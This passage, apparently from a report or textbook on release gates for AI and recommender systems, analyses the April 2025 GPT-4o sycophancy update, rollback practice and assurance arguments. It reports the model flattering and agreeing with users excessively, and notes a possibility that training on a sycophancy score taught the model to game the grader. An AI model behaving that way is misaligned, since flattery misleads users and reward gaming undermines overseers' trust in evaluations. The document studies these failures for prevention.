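- The simulation exceeds a limit under a user model that fits the data. The operator may run a small live test to find out whether that model is right, but does not release the policy widely.
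- The top of the confidence interval for a harm in the live test is above the limit. The operator collects more data or ends the test, as its stopping rules require.
- Monitoring shows that the production policy has exceeded a limit. The operator rolls it back.
- The measurements themselves are faulty. For example, if a test assigns a million users to two equal groups and ends up with 502,000 and 498,000, chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 tests. Something is probably wrong with the assignment or the log.

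Good results from offline estimates and simulations can justify a small live test, but not a full release of a policy that keeps retraining. Gains in clicks or viewing time should never be a reason to lift a block on release.

Having so many checks that can each block a release will stop some harmless releases. With ten independent harms and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 40% of harmless releases will trigger at least one block. Repeating a failed check on fresh data, and blocking only if it fails again, reduces this to about 2.5%, but it delays the release and misses some real harms. For a harm as serious as a fatal dose, the operator shouldn't let a passed repeat override the original finding.

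If expert testers feel that something is wrong but can't measure it, the team should still hold the release for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, while somebody turns the concern into a measure and tests it. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 and went ahead with the release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings and judged updates partly by how people used them. Although a chat model doesn't choose from a catalogue, OpenAI therefore faced much the same decision as the operator of a recommender.

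OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chat models. A model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

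A small change in weights can alter which reply ranks first. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total score, the honest reply ranks first, by 0.90 to 0.82. At 40%, the flattering reply ranks first, by 0.84 to 0.80.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the test group was also more likely to return daily, according to four employees. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released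 the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions late at night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
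| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a fuller account and a list of changes |

In the first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a late-March version that was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The model already in production was therefore a poor baseline for judging the April update.

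### Which check would have caught it

An offline test for sycophancy is the check most likely to have stopped the April version. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged the behaviour, and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI could have collected conversations in which users proposed bad plans, had graders mark unearned praise without knowing which version had written it, and compared the update with versions from before March. OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score for the April version, so we can't be sure the test would have stopped it. But users complained about the flattery almost immediately, which suggests it was not hard to detect.

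OpenAI could have caught the problem without adding users to the A/B test. It had the replies that the test group received and could have graded a random sample of them for flattery. Running the test longer with the same measures might only have strengthened the case for release, since the update also did well on daily return.

The good A/B result was a poor reason to overrule the testers. Suppose 5% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and testers object to 60% of those and 10% of the others. An objection raises the chance that an update is seriously sycophantic from 5% to 24%. If flattery pleases users, sycophantic updates will also do better in A/B tests. If 90% of them pass, compared with 60% of the others, then passing raises the chance from 24% to 32% for an update the testers objected to.

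A slower rollout would have limited the damage, but even 1% of ChatGPT's users was 5 million people a week.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and only testers had raised concerns. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give testers' judgement more weight, and sometimes let users opt in to an "alpha" phase. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations, A/B tests and checks against its published principles, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

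There is good evidence that OpenAI added the sycophancy evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that the grader scores well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that independent groups at Stanford and MIT found GPT-5 better than its predecessor in conversations about mental health, though the Stanford group found that it missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

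OpenAI also tested some smaller changes for sycophancy. Dataconomy (2025) quotes the company as saying that GPT-5's selectable personalities met its internal bar for reducing sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an announcement that a "warmer" GPT-5 had shown no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. Neither quotation includes a figure. The safety sections of the 2026 cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant report no sycophancy score, but they include new tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot in long simulated conversations.

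Outsiders can't easily check whether testers can now block a launch, because system cards describe models that OpenAI did release. The cards do show that a worse offline score is not enough to block one. GPT-5.5 Instant's share of acceptable replies fell from 86.7% to 70.3% on gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content, and both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI released it with an extra filter for sexual content and additional protections for users it believed to be under 18. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, replays predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, a relative increase of 40%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that this met the company's safety bar but doesn't state the bar's value alongside the forecast. These decisions may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't judge them without knowing the limits.

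The pressure to increase usage also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What a rollback leaves behind

After a rollback, the clicks recorded under the bad policy stay in the log and can influence the next model. Suppose weight-loss videos normally get 4% of clicks, a bad policy doubles this to 8% for five days, and the operator trains the next model on the last 30 days of clicks. The topic's share of the training data is then (25 × 4% + 5 × 8%) / 30, or about 4.7%. If the next model gives each topic the same share of the feed as it had of those clicks, it will start by showing 17% too many weight-loss videos. If users click all topics equally often, further retraining will not bring the share all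 the way back to 4%. If only 1% of users had received the bad policy, the excess would have been about 0.2%.

OpenAI did not explain in either statement what it did with the ratings users gave the flattering version.

Users may also have changed. The experiment on X suggests that those who followed new accounts under the bad policy will usually keep them. People can also become attached to a system's behaviour, as some did with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI made the model warmer after complaints that it was too formal. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but withdrew it only in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Months of flattery may have led people to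 expect it, or some may always have preferred a warm tone. To tell which, OpenAI would have needed a comparison group that had never used the flattering versions.

Creators respond to a policy too. If weight-loss videos suddenly get twice the audience, people will make more of them, and after a rollback the restored policy will select from a catalogue with more weight-loss videos.

### Repairing the log and checking on users

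The operator should take these steps after a rollback:

1. **Restore a version that passes.** A quick partial fix, such as a cap on the affected topic, can reduce the harm while engineers restore the retrieval model, the ranking model and the weights together. The operator then tests the restored version against the harm limits, because it may share the fault.
2. **Quarantine the affected logs.** Engineers use the model version in each record to exclude the bad policy's data from training. They keep these records, with restricted access, to find out who saw what. They also recalculate anything derived from the clicks, such as like counts and viewing histories, and check which other models trained on them.
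3. **Retrain from an earlier point.** If a model updates continuously, cleaning the log does not remove what the model has already learned from it. Engineers return to the last saved version from before the bad policy and train it on clean data only.
4. **Measure the users again.** The operator compares exposed users with the frozen reference group after two, six and twelve weeks, using surveys and identical random videos. It includes people who have left, and offers everyone a list of the accounts they followed during those days and a way to reset their viewing history.
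5. **Check what creators are making.** If the topic's share of new uploads remains high, the operator keeps the temporary cap and tells creators that the ranking has changed.

Quarantine removes the early clicks on videos that first appeared during those five days. The operator can show these videos in a few random places to collect new clicks. If the bad policy chose videos partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice, analysts could reweight its data instead of discarding it, unless users' tastes had changed in the meantime.

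### An assurance argument for a video feed

An assurance argument sets out the claims behind a decision and the evidence for each. In a hypothetical example, an operator wants to release a new policy to all adults for twelve weekly retrainings. It has already run a live test over twelve retrainings, which included 40,000 adults with the new policy and 40,000 with a frozen reference policy. The new policy trained only on clicks from its own group. All the adults in both groups had watched exactly one weight-loss video in the previous four weeks.

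| Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption | Event that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of 30 weight-loss videos a week protects most adults | Written judgement of clinicians and former patients | The number of videos is a fair proxy for harm | Research or complaints show harm at lower numbers |
| Exposure stayed within the limits in the test | 1.12 times the reference (95% interval 1.07 to 1.17), and 0.8% of users above the cap (0.7% to 0.9%) | The classifier finds 80% of such videos under both policies | Reviewers find that it catches fewer than 75% under the new policy |
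| Exposure will stay within the limits after release | Simulated exposure peaks at 1.22 times the reference across all user models that fit the test | Creators will not make many more such videos | A weekly check exceeds a limit, or the topic's share of uploads rises by a quarter |
| The policy does not increase viewing that users regret | 9% in each group want fewer such videos (2,000 answers per group, difference −1.8 to +1.8 points) | People who did not answer feel the same | A follow-up of non-respondents and leavers finds a gap above 2 points |
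| Users' tastes have not shifted much | Click rates on identical random videos are 11.2% and 11.0% (difference −0.2 to +0.6 points) | Twelve weeks is long enough for a shift to appear | The difference reaches 1 point |
| Few minors receive the policy | An audit of 3,000 supposedly adult accounts found 15 minors | The audit identified people's ages correctly | A later audit finds more than 1% |
| The operator can undo the release | A rehearsal restored both models and the weights in three hours, and the restored version met the limits | The older version still copes with new videos | A monthly rehearsal fails |

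The event in the second row is based on the test result. If the classifier detects 80% of the videos under the reference policy and 75% under the new one, the top of the interval rises from 1.17 to 1.17 × 80/75, or about 1.25, which is the limit.

The first claim is the hardest to defend, because it is based on judgement and every other exposure figure depends on it. An outside critic should start with it, perhaps by asking how the clinicians arrived at 30 and whether people with a history of eating disorders need a lower cap.

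The person who set the harm limits should sign the argument. If one of the first three claims or the claim about minors fails, the operator returns the affected users to the reference policy. If regret or tastes change, the operator stops retraining and investigates. If it can no longer undo the release, it stops retraining until a rehearsal succeeds. Approval ends after the twelfth retraining because neither the test nor the simulation covered a longer period.
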